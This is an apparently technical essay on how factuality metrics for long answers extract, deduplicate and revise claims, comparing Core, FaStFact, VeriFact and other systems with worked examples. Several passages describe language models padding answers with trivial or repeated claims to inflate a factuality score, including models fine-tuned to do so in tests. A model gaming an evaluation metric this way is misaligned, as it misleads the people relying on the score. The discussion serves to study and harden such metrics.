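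The 2.7-point rise probably overstates the effect. The filter removed about 3% of the claims, and even if Wikipedia supported none of them, removing 3% of a single pooled list would raise a score of 35.3 by only about 1 point. With WiCE's prompt, the score rose by 4.2 points, although the filter removed about 1% to 2% of the claims.

Refusals are a likely reason for the difference. FActScore averages over biographies, and the dataset included replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information on a person named…". If the filter discards every claim from a refusal, the average may no longer include that reply's very low score.

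The results for individual models fit this explanation. With FActScore's prompt, ChatGPT's score rose by 7.7 points, Vicuna 13B's by 7.6 and GPT-4's by 6.1, while the scores of six of the 12 models changed by less than 1 point. ChatGPT's filtered score of 59.9 is also close to the 60.4 that Min and colleagues, whose definition of FActScore excludes refusals, reported. The effect of hallucinated claims in ordinary biographies may therefore be closer to the changes of less than 1 point seen in those six models.

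*PremiseCheck* suggests a larger effect, though on a different task. Song, Yan and colleagues tested two rewriting prompts with the same verifier on 216 comments from reviews of machine-learning papers. The prompt that produced a shorter list and left out premises the reviewer had not stated raised AUROC from 60.8 to 68.7. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a comment with a factual error scores lower than a correct one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

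Part of the gain may come from the shorter list, which gives the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake, rather than from avoiding invented premises. The estimates are also imprecise because only 46 of the comments had errors.

This system is also unusually sensitive to hallucinated claims because it gives each comment the score of its weakest premise. On the language-processing reviews, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 3.3 premises per comment. If it invented 5% of them and the verifier rejected all the invented ones, about 15% of comments would get a low score for something the reviewer never said, while factual precision could fall by at most 5 points.

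## How do repeated claims change the score?

A claim that repeats another claim in the list can distort the score, even if it follows from the answer and makes sense on its own. The repetition can come from the extractor or from the answer itself.

The extractor can split one sentence too finely. In the SAFE output that Wan and colleagues inspected, one sentence produced the claims that a posteriori knowledge relies on empirical evidence and that it relies on empirical evidence for justification. The extractor can also copy context into many claims. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, DnD extracted the short claims "'Schindler's List' is a film" and "'Schindler's List' was directed by Steven Spielberg" from a sentence about Liam Neeson. It then expanded the first to "'Schindler's List' is a film directed by Steven Spielberg", which contains the second.

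In other cases, the answer itself repeats a point, for example in its introduction, body and summary, and an extractor that processes one sentence at a time has no record of the earlier claims. Wan and colleagues report that this happens more often as answers get longer. A model may also pad its answer to raise its score. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example text that states in 20 different ways that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian.

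### Copies act as weights

Suppose the evidence supports a share p of the distinct facts in a list. The true facts appear a times each on average, and the false ones b times. If all copies of a fact get the same verdict, precision is

P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The effect of repeated claims on precision depends only on how often true facts recur relative to false ones. If both recur equally often, precision is the same as when each fact is counted once, however long the list gets. If that precision is 0.80, it rises to 0.86 when each true fact appears, on average, 1.5 times as often as each false one, and falls to 0.73 when each false fact appears 1.5 times as often as each true one.

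Recall is easier to inflate, because it depends on the number of supported claims. An answer with five true facts and no false ones has an F1@10 of 0.67, which becomes 1 if the extractor lists each fact twice.

### How Core selects claims

Jiang and colleagues designed Core as a filter between extraction and verification. It selects a subset of the claims, and the verifier judges only those. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core selects claim i and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the claim's weight. Core solves this problem:

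Maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, subject to

1. xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i;
2. c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ 0, where cᵢ = t − 1 if the source sentence entails claim i, and cᵢ = t if it does not.

The first constraint prevents Core from selecting two claims if one makes the other redundant. The second limits hallucinated claims by requiring at least a fraction t of the selected claims to follow from their source. If Core selects f claims that follow from their source and u that don't, this constraint becomes (t − 1)f + tu ≤ 0.

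The weights measure how informative a claim is. The user first writes a list of "bleached" claims, which are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, the list includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X exists". The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | bleached claims),

so a surprising claim gets a high weight and an obvious one a weight near zero. A language model trained to estimate such probabilities compares c with each bleached claim in turn, and Core uses the lowest resulting weight. If a bleached claim entails c, Core is supposed to set the weight to zero. It then subtracts a small constant from every weight, so that obvious claims become negative and drop out. (The formula printed for this step zeroes the claims that are *not* entailed, which must be a misprint.)

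The table applies this to five claims that an extractor might produce from the bridge answer. The probabilities are invented. The bridge actually opened in 1934.

| Claim | Probability | Weight | Supported? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Falk designed the Orsel Bridge | 0.01 | 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| The architect of the Orsel Bridge was Ines Falk | 0.01 | 4.6 | Yes | No |
| The Orsel Bridge opened in 1932 | 0.02 | 3.9 | No | Yes |
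| The Orsel Bridge opened in the 1930s | 0.15 | 1.9 | Yes | No |
| The Orsel Bridge is a bridge | 1 | Just below 0 | Yes | No |

The first two claims entail each other, so Core can select only one. Opening in 1932 entails opening in the 1930s, and the exact year has the higher weight. Precision falls from 4/5 to 1/2. The weights affect only the selection, so the two selected claims count equally in the final score.

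If all claims had equal weight, Core would select as many as possible. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, from "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "was a pilot". Each entails the next, so Core can select only one. With equal weights, all four choices score the same, so Core might not select the most informative.

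However, informativeness weights don't always favour the fuller claim. Core selects a combined claim over its two parts only if the combined claim's probability is lower than the product of theirs. "The coin lands heads and tails" has a probability of zero, so Core selects that claim and the score is 0% instead of 50%. But the two traits in "excellent communication and interpersonal skills" tend to go together. If each has a probability of 0.3 and both together 0.2, the parts have a total weight of 2.4 and the combined claim only 1.6. Core would select the two parts, so a finely split sentence can still count twice.

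### Tests with padded answers

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained models to pad their answers. They wrote two padded biographies for each of five people, one trivial and one repetitive. The repetitive ones also listed several alternatives when a fact was uncertain. They used these examples to generate more padded text, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 on it. The table shows Mistral's precision, in percent, before and after Core filtered the claims.

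| Metric and topic | Ordinary answers | Trivial answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| FActScore with finer splitting, biographies | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 |
| SAFE, biographies | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| FActScore, culture and entertainment | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
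| FActScore, geography | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| SAFE, medicine | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

Without Core, padding raised the score in every row of the table. Even GPT-2 got a FActScore of 82.2 for trivial biographies, 28 points higher than Mistral's score for ordinary ones. Core reduced GPT-2's score to 0.7.

Removing duplicates can't by itself explain why the repetitive answers score low. If an answer states one true fact 20 times, perfect deduplication leaves one true claim and a precision of 100%. Some of the drop probably comes from the lists of alternatives, most of which would be false. Core's weights may also favour the most surprising paraphrase. Among the 20 sentences about Kalki Koechlin, "represents Indian culture" is more surprising than "is an Indian citizen", and evidence is less likely to support it. Answers with no claims left may also have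 scored zero. Core therefore penalizes padded answers, which helps prevent manipulation, but its score for them does not measure the precision of their distinct facts.

In a second test, the researchers took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made about half of them false, and merged the result into new summaries. They then appended padded sentences. With fewer than ten of these, a corrupted summary scored higher than the clean one on FActScore, but this never happened with Core.

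These tests favour Core because the bleached claims closely match the padding. The bleached claims include "somebody knows X" and "X has some abilities", and the trivial training examples include "Somebody knows Emmett Skilton" and "Adil Rami has certain abilities". A model trained on a factuality reward would more likely add informative facts that don't answer the question, such as what garden designers do. Core can also give zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences, but that depends on a separate relevance judgement. Such padding matters in practice. For training methods that produced long answers, Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-based instructions.

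Core also lowers the scores of honest answers. Ordinary medical answers lost 12 points, and without human labels we can't tell whether Core removed real repetition from them or useful claims that only looked obvious.

### Filtering DnDScore's claim lists

Wanner and colleagues applied Core to the biographies they had used to compare ways of splitting sentences and adding context. The biographies came from ordinary models that were not rewarded for padding them. The scores in the table are for claims verified without separate context.

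| Claim list | Claims before | Claims after | Removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 24.0 | 45% | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Split, then add context | 43.5 | 20.9 | 52% | 46.0 | 43.5 |
| Add context, then split | 45.5 | 24.1 | 47% | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Both in one prompt, short claims | 36.0 | 22.4 | 38% | 35.9 | 35.4 |
| Both in one prompt, expanded claims | 36.0 | 19.8 | 45% | 47.7 | 45.7 |

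Adding context to existing claims made them more redundant. Core removed 45% of the claims from the split-only list, but 52% after context was added to each claim. The one-prompt method showed the same pattern.

Core's removal rates are much higher than the 7.3% of FaStFact's claims that human annotators removed as redundant. One reason is that Core removes any claim that a more specific one entails. For example, it would remove "Liam Neeson gained recognition" if another claim said "Liam Neeson gained recognition in the mid-1990s", though many annotators might keep both. Core also removes trivial claims and some that don't follow from the source, so its removal rates don't measure duplication alone.

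Even so, removing about half of the claims lowered precision by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, probably because the verifier had accepted the removed and kept claims at fairly similar rates. In the split-only list, it had accepted an average of roughly 34% of the claims that Core removed and 32% of those it kept. When context came before the split, the averages were about 49% and 41%, which fits Wanner and colleagues' concern that this method repeats easily verified descriptions.

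F1@K would change much more. In the list with context added before the split, the number of supported claims falls from about 20 to 10. With K fixed at 20, recall would drop from 1 to 0.49 and F1@20 from about 0.62 to 0.45. Setting K from the filtered lists instead would remove most of that drop.

Core also missed some duplicates. After filtering, one biography of Dr. Dre still had several claims equivalent to "Dr. Dre was a rapper", which Wanner and colleagues attribute to small differences in the wording of the added context. Partial overlap is even harder for a rule based on entailment to handle. In their example of context added after splitting, one claim dates Liam Neeson's rise to the mid-1990s and another credits it to "Schindler's List", but both include the description "the actor from Northern Ireland". Neither claim entails the other, so Core can keep both, and if the description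 were false, a strict verifier would reject both because of it.

### Counting repeated units once in TriQua

TriQua avoids some of this overlap by counting triples and qualifiers separately, but it may still count the same qualifier twice. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence credits Ronaldo with two trophies, the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil, during his time at Corinthians. TriQua may extract one triple for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both, which makes four units for three pieces of information. If only the club were wrong, the sentence would score 2/4 with the repeat and 2/3 without it.

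The TriQua paper measures the effect by scoring the same 157 biographies with and without repeated units. The table shows the mean absolute error against human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Repeats counted | Repeats counted once | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0850 | 0.0821 | 0.0029 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.0880 | 0.0824 | 0.0056 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0880 | 0.0845 | 0.0035 |
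| GLM-5 | 0.0864 | 0.0806 | 0.0058 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0822 | 0.0785 | 0.0037 |

The error fell with all five models, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, or 3% to 7% of the total error of about 8 points. All five tests used the same biographies, so the five improvements are not independent evidence. By comparison, scoring triples and qualifiers separately instead of as whole claims had already reduced the error by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

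Deduplication might matter more than this, for at least two reasons. First, the human scores come from lists of facts that could also contain repeats, so removing repeats from TriQua's list could increase the measured error. Second, the answers were ChatGPT biographies, which tend to be short and give each fact once. An essay with a summary at the end would be a stronger test.

### FaStFact's penalty for too many claims

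Instead of removing duplicates, a metric can penalize lists that are too long. Under SAFE's recall formula, extra supported claims never lower the score. According to Wan and colleagues, SAFE's developers defended this by arguing that language models don't repeat facts. FaStFact replaces the formula with

R = 2 / (1 + exp(g × |S − K′|)),

where S is the number of supported claims and g sets how steep the penalty is. K′ is the number of checkable claims that human annotators think an extractor should get from that particular answer. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and falls equally on either side.

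The bridge answer has K′ = 10, with eight true claims and two false ones. The table shows how extra copies of true claims would change its score when g = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Extra copies | S | Precision | SAFE's F1@10 | FaStFact's recall | FaStFact's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
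| 6 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

FaStFact penalizes heavy repetition, but the first two copies raise the score. The formula compares the number of supported claims with a target that includes false claims, so copies of true claims can make up for the shortfall caused by false ones. The score doesn't drop below its starting point until the sixth copy.

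Wan and colleagues describe the penalty as applying to the number of claims extracted, which would work better. If S in the formula were the total number of claims, the original list would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, and two extra copies would reduce the F1 to 0.87.

The penalty also applies mainly to the extractor's mistakes, although Wan and colleagues present it as a remedy for verbose answers. If a model adds 20 distinct but trivial facts, the annotators should count them, so K′ rises by 20 and the answer gets no penalty for its length. If the model repeats a fact, the annotators count it once, and the score depends on whether the extractor lists it again. Two models with equally repetitive answers could get different scores if the extractor merges one model's repeats but not the other's.

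This makes the formula better suited to testing extractors than to ranking models. A new model's answers also lack a human count. Wan and colleagues' annotators worked on answers from four models, but the leaderboard includes others, such as o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so K′ for those models must have come from another source.

The strength of the penalty is also unclear. SAFE's number of claims differed from the human count by 14.3 on average, yet Wan and colleagues report an F1@K′ of 0.96 for it. With g = 0.1, a list with 14 excess supported claims could score at most about 0.56. Either g was far smaller, so a few duplicates would barely lower the score, or the comparison didn't apply the formula as stated.

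### When are two claims the same?

Every deduplication method needs a rule for deciding which claims match. The simplest rule requires identical wording, perhaps after removing punctuation. It rarely merges claims that differ in meaning, but it misses every paraphrase.

A similarity threshold can catch some paraphrases. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that turns research findings into recommendations. The system represents each claim by its words, giving less weight to common ones. It treats two claims as duplicates if their cosine similarity, a measure of overlap that reaches 1 for identical claims, exceeds 0.8, and keeps the one it ranks higher. Embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers, reportedly added little, partly because a language model later compares claims such as "reduces mortality" and "improves survival".

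In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) use embeddings more cautiously. To find other mentions of a patient's medical event, they collect notes with an embedding similarity of at least 0.40, along with notes found by keyword. The low threshold is safe because it only selects candidates, and a language model then decides whether each note describes the same event.

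Their separate prompt for removing repeated facts has rules that would also suit factuality evaluation. The model removes any fact that is a subset of another. It keeps two similar facts if their dates differ, because they may describe separate events, such as two blood tests with the same result. It also keeps both facts when they contradict each other.

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model similar rules for merging claims from search agents' reports. Claims that state the same fact in different words count as duplicates, but claims with different data do not. If one claim contains another, the model keeps the shorter one unless that would lose key information. If a fact appears in both the text and a table, however, the model keeps both claims.

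The table applies four rules to pairs of claims about the bridge. The similarity figures use plain word counts.

| Pair | Identical wording | Similarity above 0.8 | Core's entailment rule | DailyReport's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Falk designed the Orsel Bridge / The architect of the Orsel Bridge was Ines Falk | Keep both | Keep both (0.74) | Keep one | Keep one |
| The Orsel Bridge opened in 1932 / The Orsel Bridge opened in 1934 | Keep both | Keep one (0.83) | Keep both | Keep both |
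| The Orsel Bridge opened in 1932 / The Orsel Bridge opened in the 1930s | Keep both | Keep one (0.82) | Keep 1932 | Keep 1932 |
| The same sentence in the text and in a table | Keep one | Keep one | Keep one | Keep both |

The similarity threshold merges two claims with contradictory dates but fails to merge a paraphrase. Giving less weight to words that appear throughout the list, such as the bridge's name, would help separate the dates. But in longer claims that differ by one number, the shared words could still dominate the similarity score.

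Language models can apply more sensible rules, but they need to compare the right claims. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), GPT-5-mini receives one sentence with its extracted facts and selects the largest subset without redundancy. This can correct a sentence split too finely, but it can't detect a point repeated three paragraphs later. Han and colleagues instead compare claims across the whole report.

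Han and colleagues also tell the model to keep both claims when it is unsure. This protects against losing information, but it isn't clearly safer for the score. In the bridge list, where precision is 0.80, an extra copy of a false claim lowers it to 0.73, while wrongly merging a distinct false claim with a true one raises it to 0.89. The argument for keeping both is stronger when people read the list to find errors, because they can ignore a duplicate but can't see a missing claim.

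### Should a repeated error count once?

If the extractor created the repetition, the error should count once, because the answer made it only once. It is harder to decide how to count an error that the answer itself repeats.

Suppose an answer makes ten distinct claims, and the only false one appears in the introduction, the body and the conclusion. Precision is 9/10 if each claim counts once and 9/12 if every occurrence counts. One argument for the lower score is that a reader is more likely to notice and remember an error that appears three times. Another is that a claim repeated this often is probably one of the answer's main points.

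A metric that counts every occurrence of a false claim should do the same for true ones, or it will penalize answers for repeating their claims in a summary. But if repeated true claims count, a model can raise its score by restating the claims it is most confident in. Counting distinct claims is therefore better for ranking or training models. An evaluator who cares about prominence can report separately how often each false claim appears, or give more weight to claims that matter more to the user's question.

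Even if a metric counts only distinct claims, one mistake can lower the score several times. If a biography gives the wrong birth year and uses it to calculate the person's age at their wedding, first election win and death, it makes four different false claims. None of them alone entails another, so neither Core nor DailyReport's rules would merge them.

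## Should an ill-formed claim be revised, discarded or prevented?

Removing a duplicate loses nothing, because another claim in the list has the same content. A dependent claim is harder to deal with, because deleting it loses information from the answer, while keeping it can distort the verdict. VeriFact revises such claims after extraction. Other systems leave them out of the score or try to extract better claims from the start.

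### How VeriFact finds and revises claims

VeriFact takes the claims extracted by SAFE's method and repairs them before verification. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B) act as judges. Each receives a claim with its context and a prompt that defines three kinds of dependence: an unclear reference, a missing comparison, and a missing condition or source. Each judge labels the claim as dependent or not, and gives the kind of dependence and a reason. If any judge flags the claim as dependent, VeriFact sends it for revision.

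To revise a claim, a model receives the question, the answer, the claim and the judge's reason. It rewrites the claim with as few extra words as possible, all taken from the answer. In the prompt's worked example, an extractor has written the claim "Taking the train or the bus would be a longer journey" from an answer about travelling from Oakland to Boston. The reason given is that the claim doesn't mention what the journey is longer than, and the revised claim adds "compared to flying".

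VeriFact looks for missing claims by matching strings. For each claim, an algorithm finds the longest run of text shared with the answer and marks it as covered. The judges then decide whether any uncovered text expresses a relation of time, cause or condition, and a further prompt checks whether an existing claim already captures the relation. If none does, a model writes a new claim.

If the extractor shortened the last sentence of the bridge answer to "The Orsel Bridge closes to lorries", the claim would share only "closes to lorries" with the original sentence, leaving "when the river floods" uncovered. The judges should recognise the uncovered text as a condition, and the model would add the claim that the Orsel Bridge closes to lorries when the River Velle floods.

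The same fault can also trigger a revision, because the judges should flag the short claim for losing its condition. The revised claim would then mean the same as the added one. As Liu and colleagues describe the system, it checks for both kinds of fault before repairing either and has no step that removes duplicates, so the flood condition could count twice.

### The cost of false alarms

The three judges, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, each agreed poorly with the human annotators. Liu and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33, although the values they list for these models average 0.38. GPT-4o caught 63% of the faults that the annotators had marked, Llama 69% and Qwen 75%. Their combined flags caught 89% of the dependent claims and 85% of the missing claims that the annotators had marked.

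If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the combination would have caught about 97%. They evidently tend to miss the same faults, so a fourth judge might not help much.

Liu and colleagues preferred high recall to close agreement because they consider false alarms fairly harmless. A sound claim should still be correct after an unnecessary revision, whereas a missed fault stays in the list.

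Many of the revisions are probably unnecessary. Qwen would flag about 30% of SAFE's claims, by the same rough calculation that earlier gave 23% for GPT-4o. At least one of the three judges would flag at least 32% of the claims, and as many as 57% if their false alarms never coincided. The annotators found only 12.7% of the claims to be dependent, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the revisions would be to sound claims.

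These revisions are harmless only if the added words are true. VeriFact takes them from the answer, which may be wrong. If it is, a strict verifier would reject a sound claim because of a mistake copied from elsewhere in the answer, as with "the 310-metre Orsel Bridge". The finding that completing claims changed 24.9% of their labels doesn't help estimate this risk, because people wrote those revisions.

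VeriFact also has no reliable way to deal with hallucinated or self-duplicated claims. Its revision prompt covers both, along with dependent claims, but its detection prompt tests only for dependence. A hallucinated claim therefore reaches revision only if a judge also considers it dependent. Even then, the model has to return a claim and can't delete it. It might change "She grew up in Orsel" to "Ines Falk grew up in Orsel", which is clearer but still invented.

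### How well does revision work?

Liu and colleagues compared VeriFact with four earlier methods. FActScore and SAFE extract claims from one sentence at a time, while Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY work from the whole answer. The last column of the table shows how many claims from a human-written list were supported by each method's own claims.

| Method | Dependent claims | Missing claims per answer | Human-written claims covered |
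|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact, three judges | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |
| VeriFact, Llama and Qwen | 26.3% | 0.76 | 86.4% |
| VeriFact, Llama only | 30.6% | 0.82 | 83.5% |
| VeriFact, Qwen only | 26.7% | 0.78 | 85.4% |

VeriFact had the lowest share of dependent claims and the best coverage. VERIFY missed fewer claims, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its longer claims, since these leave less text uncovered. Qwen alone did almost as well as all three judges together and needed only a third of the detection calls, so most users could probably do without the other two.

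The comparison favours VeriFact in several ways. The earlier methods all ran on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, while VeriFact's judges were much newer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better models rather than the extra step. Running SAFE's revision prompt on GPT-4o would have helped separate the two effects.

VeriFact also had unusually many faults to correct, because it starts with SAFE's claims and GPT-4o had selected answers from which SAFE extracted many faulty ones. In ordinary answers, revision would help less, and a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

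GPT-4o was also both a judge and the grader, with the same detection prompt in both roles. A claim revised to fix a problem GPT-4o flagged is likely to pass when GPT-4o checks it again. But the version without GPT-4o among the judges still had only 26.3% dependent claims, so this overlap can explain at most about 4 points of VeriFact's 19-point lead over Factcheck-GPT. Human graders might have found a different lead, given how often GPT-4o's labels differed from the annotators'.

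The coverage result needs similar caution because the annotators appear to have made their lists by correcting SAFE's claims, which would favour methods that split sentences as SAFE does. The fairest comparison is therefore between SAFE, with 77.5% coverage, and VeriFact, with 87.1%.

### The case for extracting once from longer passages

Wan and colleagues argue against adding more steps. They say later checks made sense for the weak extractors of 2023 but are now a "redundant legacy practice" that costs money and introduces errors.

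By their count, SAFE needs N + (3 + q)M model calls to check an answer with N sentences and M claims, where q is the number of searches per claim. Of these calls, 2M are for revision and relevance checks. VeriScore needs N + M calls. FaStFact needs N/w + pM, where w is the number of sentences it processes at once and p is the share of claims that need evidence.

The bridge answer has five sentences and ten claims. With one search per claim, SAFE would make 45 calls and VeriScore 15. FaStFact would make 5 calls if it processed the whole answer at once and four claims needed evidence. VeriFact's judges would make 30 calls just to look for dependent claims.

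FaStFact puts all the requirements for a good claim into one extraction prompt. The model must extract only checkable statements, use names instead of pronouns, and include the time and place when available. In the same call, it judges from its own knowledge whether each claim is true. If the verdict on a claim is definite and its probability is high enough, FaStFact skips the evidence search for that claim.

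Wan and colleagues report an average of 5,615 tokens per answer for FaStFact, 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. These figures cover the whole pipeline, so some of the reduction comes from skipped searches and not from simpler extraction. The paper's leaderboard lists much higher token counts for FaStFact, between about 14,900 and 30,000 per answer, for the four models whose answers make up the benchmark. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

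Wan and colleagues varied the window from one sentence to the entire answer. Larger windows used fewer tokens. The answers averaged 31 sentences, and the number of claims came closest to the human count with windows of 28 sentences or more, which covered most or all of a typical answer.

This result is weak evidence of the claims' quality, because a list of the right length can still contain the wrong claims. The human count also came from annotators who had edited FaStFact's own output. If FaStFact used long windows to produce that output, some of the agreement would be due to the annotators' starting point.

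The VeriFact paper gives better support for using longer passages. It compared four methods that used the same model. Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY, which worked from the whole answer, had 41.7% and 43.4% dependent claims, against 56.7% and 70.4% for the two methods that worked sentence by sentence. Three of the paper's authors had also helped to develop VERIFY, but not Factcheck-GPT. The prompts differed, so passage length may not explain the whole gap.

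Longer passages may also make an extractor miss claims. Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY both used the whole answer, but of the four methods, Factcheck-GPT missed the most claims and VERIFY the fewest. VeriFastScore sometimes extracted claims only from the end of an answer. The extractor and its prompt probably matter as much as the length of the passage.

### Do relevance checks remove good claims?

The evidence that later checks do harm is weaker than it looks. Wan and colleagues used a model to judge VeriScore, and the model attributed 6.6 to 12.7 missing claims per 100 extracted to a relevance check, but VeriScore has no separate step for checking relevance.

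The judge's instructions probably produced this result. The judge received only the text and the extracted claims, and had to put every missing claim into one of two categories. The prompt defined "missed by the extractor" as applying to claims spread over several sentences, so if VeriScore overlooked a fact stated in a single sentence, the only category left was removal by a relevance check.

The percentages are better read as a rough count of omissions from single sentences. Omissions of claims that spanned several sentences were rarer, at 2.5 to 7.1 per 100. This somewhat weakens the case for longer windows, whose clearest advantage is letting the extractor connect sentences.

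The stronger evidence against relevance checks is the SAFE output where such a check removed the definition of a priori knowledge. This example shows that the error happens, but not how often. FaStFact's extraction prompt still has the model label irrelevant claims.

### How discarding changes the score

FaStFact can also discard a claim during verification. One example in its verification prompt is "Alma Katsu spent her childhood there". According to the evidence, she spent much of her childhood in Concord, Massachusetts, but the correct label is "unverifiable" because the claim doesn't identify the place. FaStFact leaves such claims out of the score. Claimify acts earlier, dropping any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve.

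Discarding avoids a verdict on a claim nobody can interpret, but it also shortens the list. Suppose a list of T claims would have precision p if every claim were well formed, and the metric discards m of them. If the evidence would have supported a share r of the discarded claims in their complete form, precision changes by

(p − r) × m/(T − m).

When r equals p, precision stays the same. But claims with conditions and comparisons are easier to damage during extraction, and a model may also get them wrong more often. Discarding the damaged claims would then raise the model's precision.

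In the table, models A and B each make 40 claims. A makes 30 simple claims, of which 27 are true, and 10 conditional claims, of which 5 are true. B makes only simple claims, and 34 are true. The extractor loses the condition in eight of A's conditional claims, four of which are true, and the metric discards all eight.

| | Precision with complete claims | Precision after discarding | F1@40 with complete claims | F1@40 after discarding |
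|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32/40 = 0.80 | 28/32 = 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 34/40 = 0.85 | 34/40 = 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Discarding the eight claims moves A ahead of B on precision, although A's answer hasn't improved. F1@40 still ranks B above A because losing four true claims lowers A's recall. The recall term would protect less against this error if someone set K from the shortened lists. Revising the eight claims correctly would leave A's precision at 0.80.

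It is unclear how often this happens, but a Japanese benchmark offers some indirect evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from 170 answers with a prompt from VeriFact. They dropped 20 claims that annotators could not interpret and kept 1,913. They then excluded 175 of those from their tests because they were opinions or otherwise could not be judged true or false.

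The second exclusion raises factual precision by about 5 points. The evidence supported 929 claims, which is 48.6% of all 1,913 but 53.5% of the 1,738 that remained. The rise may be justified, since an opinion isn't a factual error, but two evaluators with different exclusion rules could not compare their scores.

Less important claims were excluded more often. Annotators found 4.8% of the claims that directly answered the question impossible to judge, compared with 8.6% of supplementary claims and 24.4% of irrelevant ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the excluded claims were mostly opinions and comments about wording, not claims that had lost a condition.

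The number of uninterpretable claims is also hard to generalize from. Niwa and colleagues dropped a claim only if all three annotators marked it as unclear, and the annotators could read the full answer, so many dependent claims would have made sense to them. If a filter did remove direct answers more often, it could also make the verifier appear more accurate. All six models the study tested were less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

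### Training an extractor to make fewer mistakes

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train an extractor so that its claims need less repair. Their model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, works through four steps for each sentence in a single call:

1. It keeps the checkable part of the sentence, or reports that there is none.
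2. It rewrites that part to make sense alone, using the question and two sentences on either side. If it can't, it says so.
3. It lists relations such as cause, time, comparison and attribution.
4. It splits the sentence into claims that preserve those relations.

Listing the relations before splitting should help the model keep conditions. For the bridge answer, the model would first record that the closure depends on a flood, then write any claims about lorries.

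The small model first learns from about 13,700 examples written by Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct formatting, accurate verification and claim quality. The verification reward is

1 − (v − y)²,

where v is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the claims are supported, and y is 1 if human annotators labelled the original text as supported and 0 if they did not. The extractor therefore earns more when its claims lead the verifier to the right verdict.

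Another model scores the quality of each claim with a checklist. A claim scores zero unless it makes exactly one checkable statement. Otherwise, usefulness for finding evidence counts for 40% of its score, explicit references for 30%, necessary qualifiers for 15% and the absence of unsupported additions for 15%. The reward is the geometric mean of all the claims' scores.

These weights penalize some of the worst defects only lightly. A claim still scores 0.85 if its only defect is an invented detail or a missing qualifier. The checklist has no penalty for duplicates or missing claims, so the extractor could raise its quality score by leaving out a claim that is hard to write well. The verification reward should discourage the extractor from omitting false claims, but the extractor could omit a true one with little penalty.

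Magomere and colleagues measured how well the final verdicts matched human labels on six test sets. The table shows macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. The "biographies" column is the average of the four sets that used Wikipedia as evidence, and the "web" column is the average of the two that used Google.

| Extractor | Biographies | Web | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
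| Llama 8B, FActScore's prompt | 67.7 | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama 8B, VeriScore's prompt | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 8B, four-step prompt, untrained | 71.6 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama 405B, four-step prompt, untrained | 74.4 | 64.5 | 71.1 |
| Llama 8B, four-step prompt, trained | 76.0 | 63.2 | 71.7 |

After training, the small model performed as well as one about 50 times its size. However, the improvement came entirely from the biographies, where macro-F1 rose by 4.4 points, while on the web sets it fell by 1.1. The reinforcement learning had used the same kind of biographies and the same verifier as the main tests, so the extractor may have learned to suit that setting rather than to write better claims in general.

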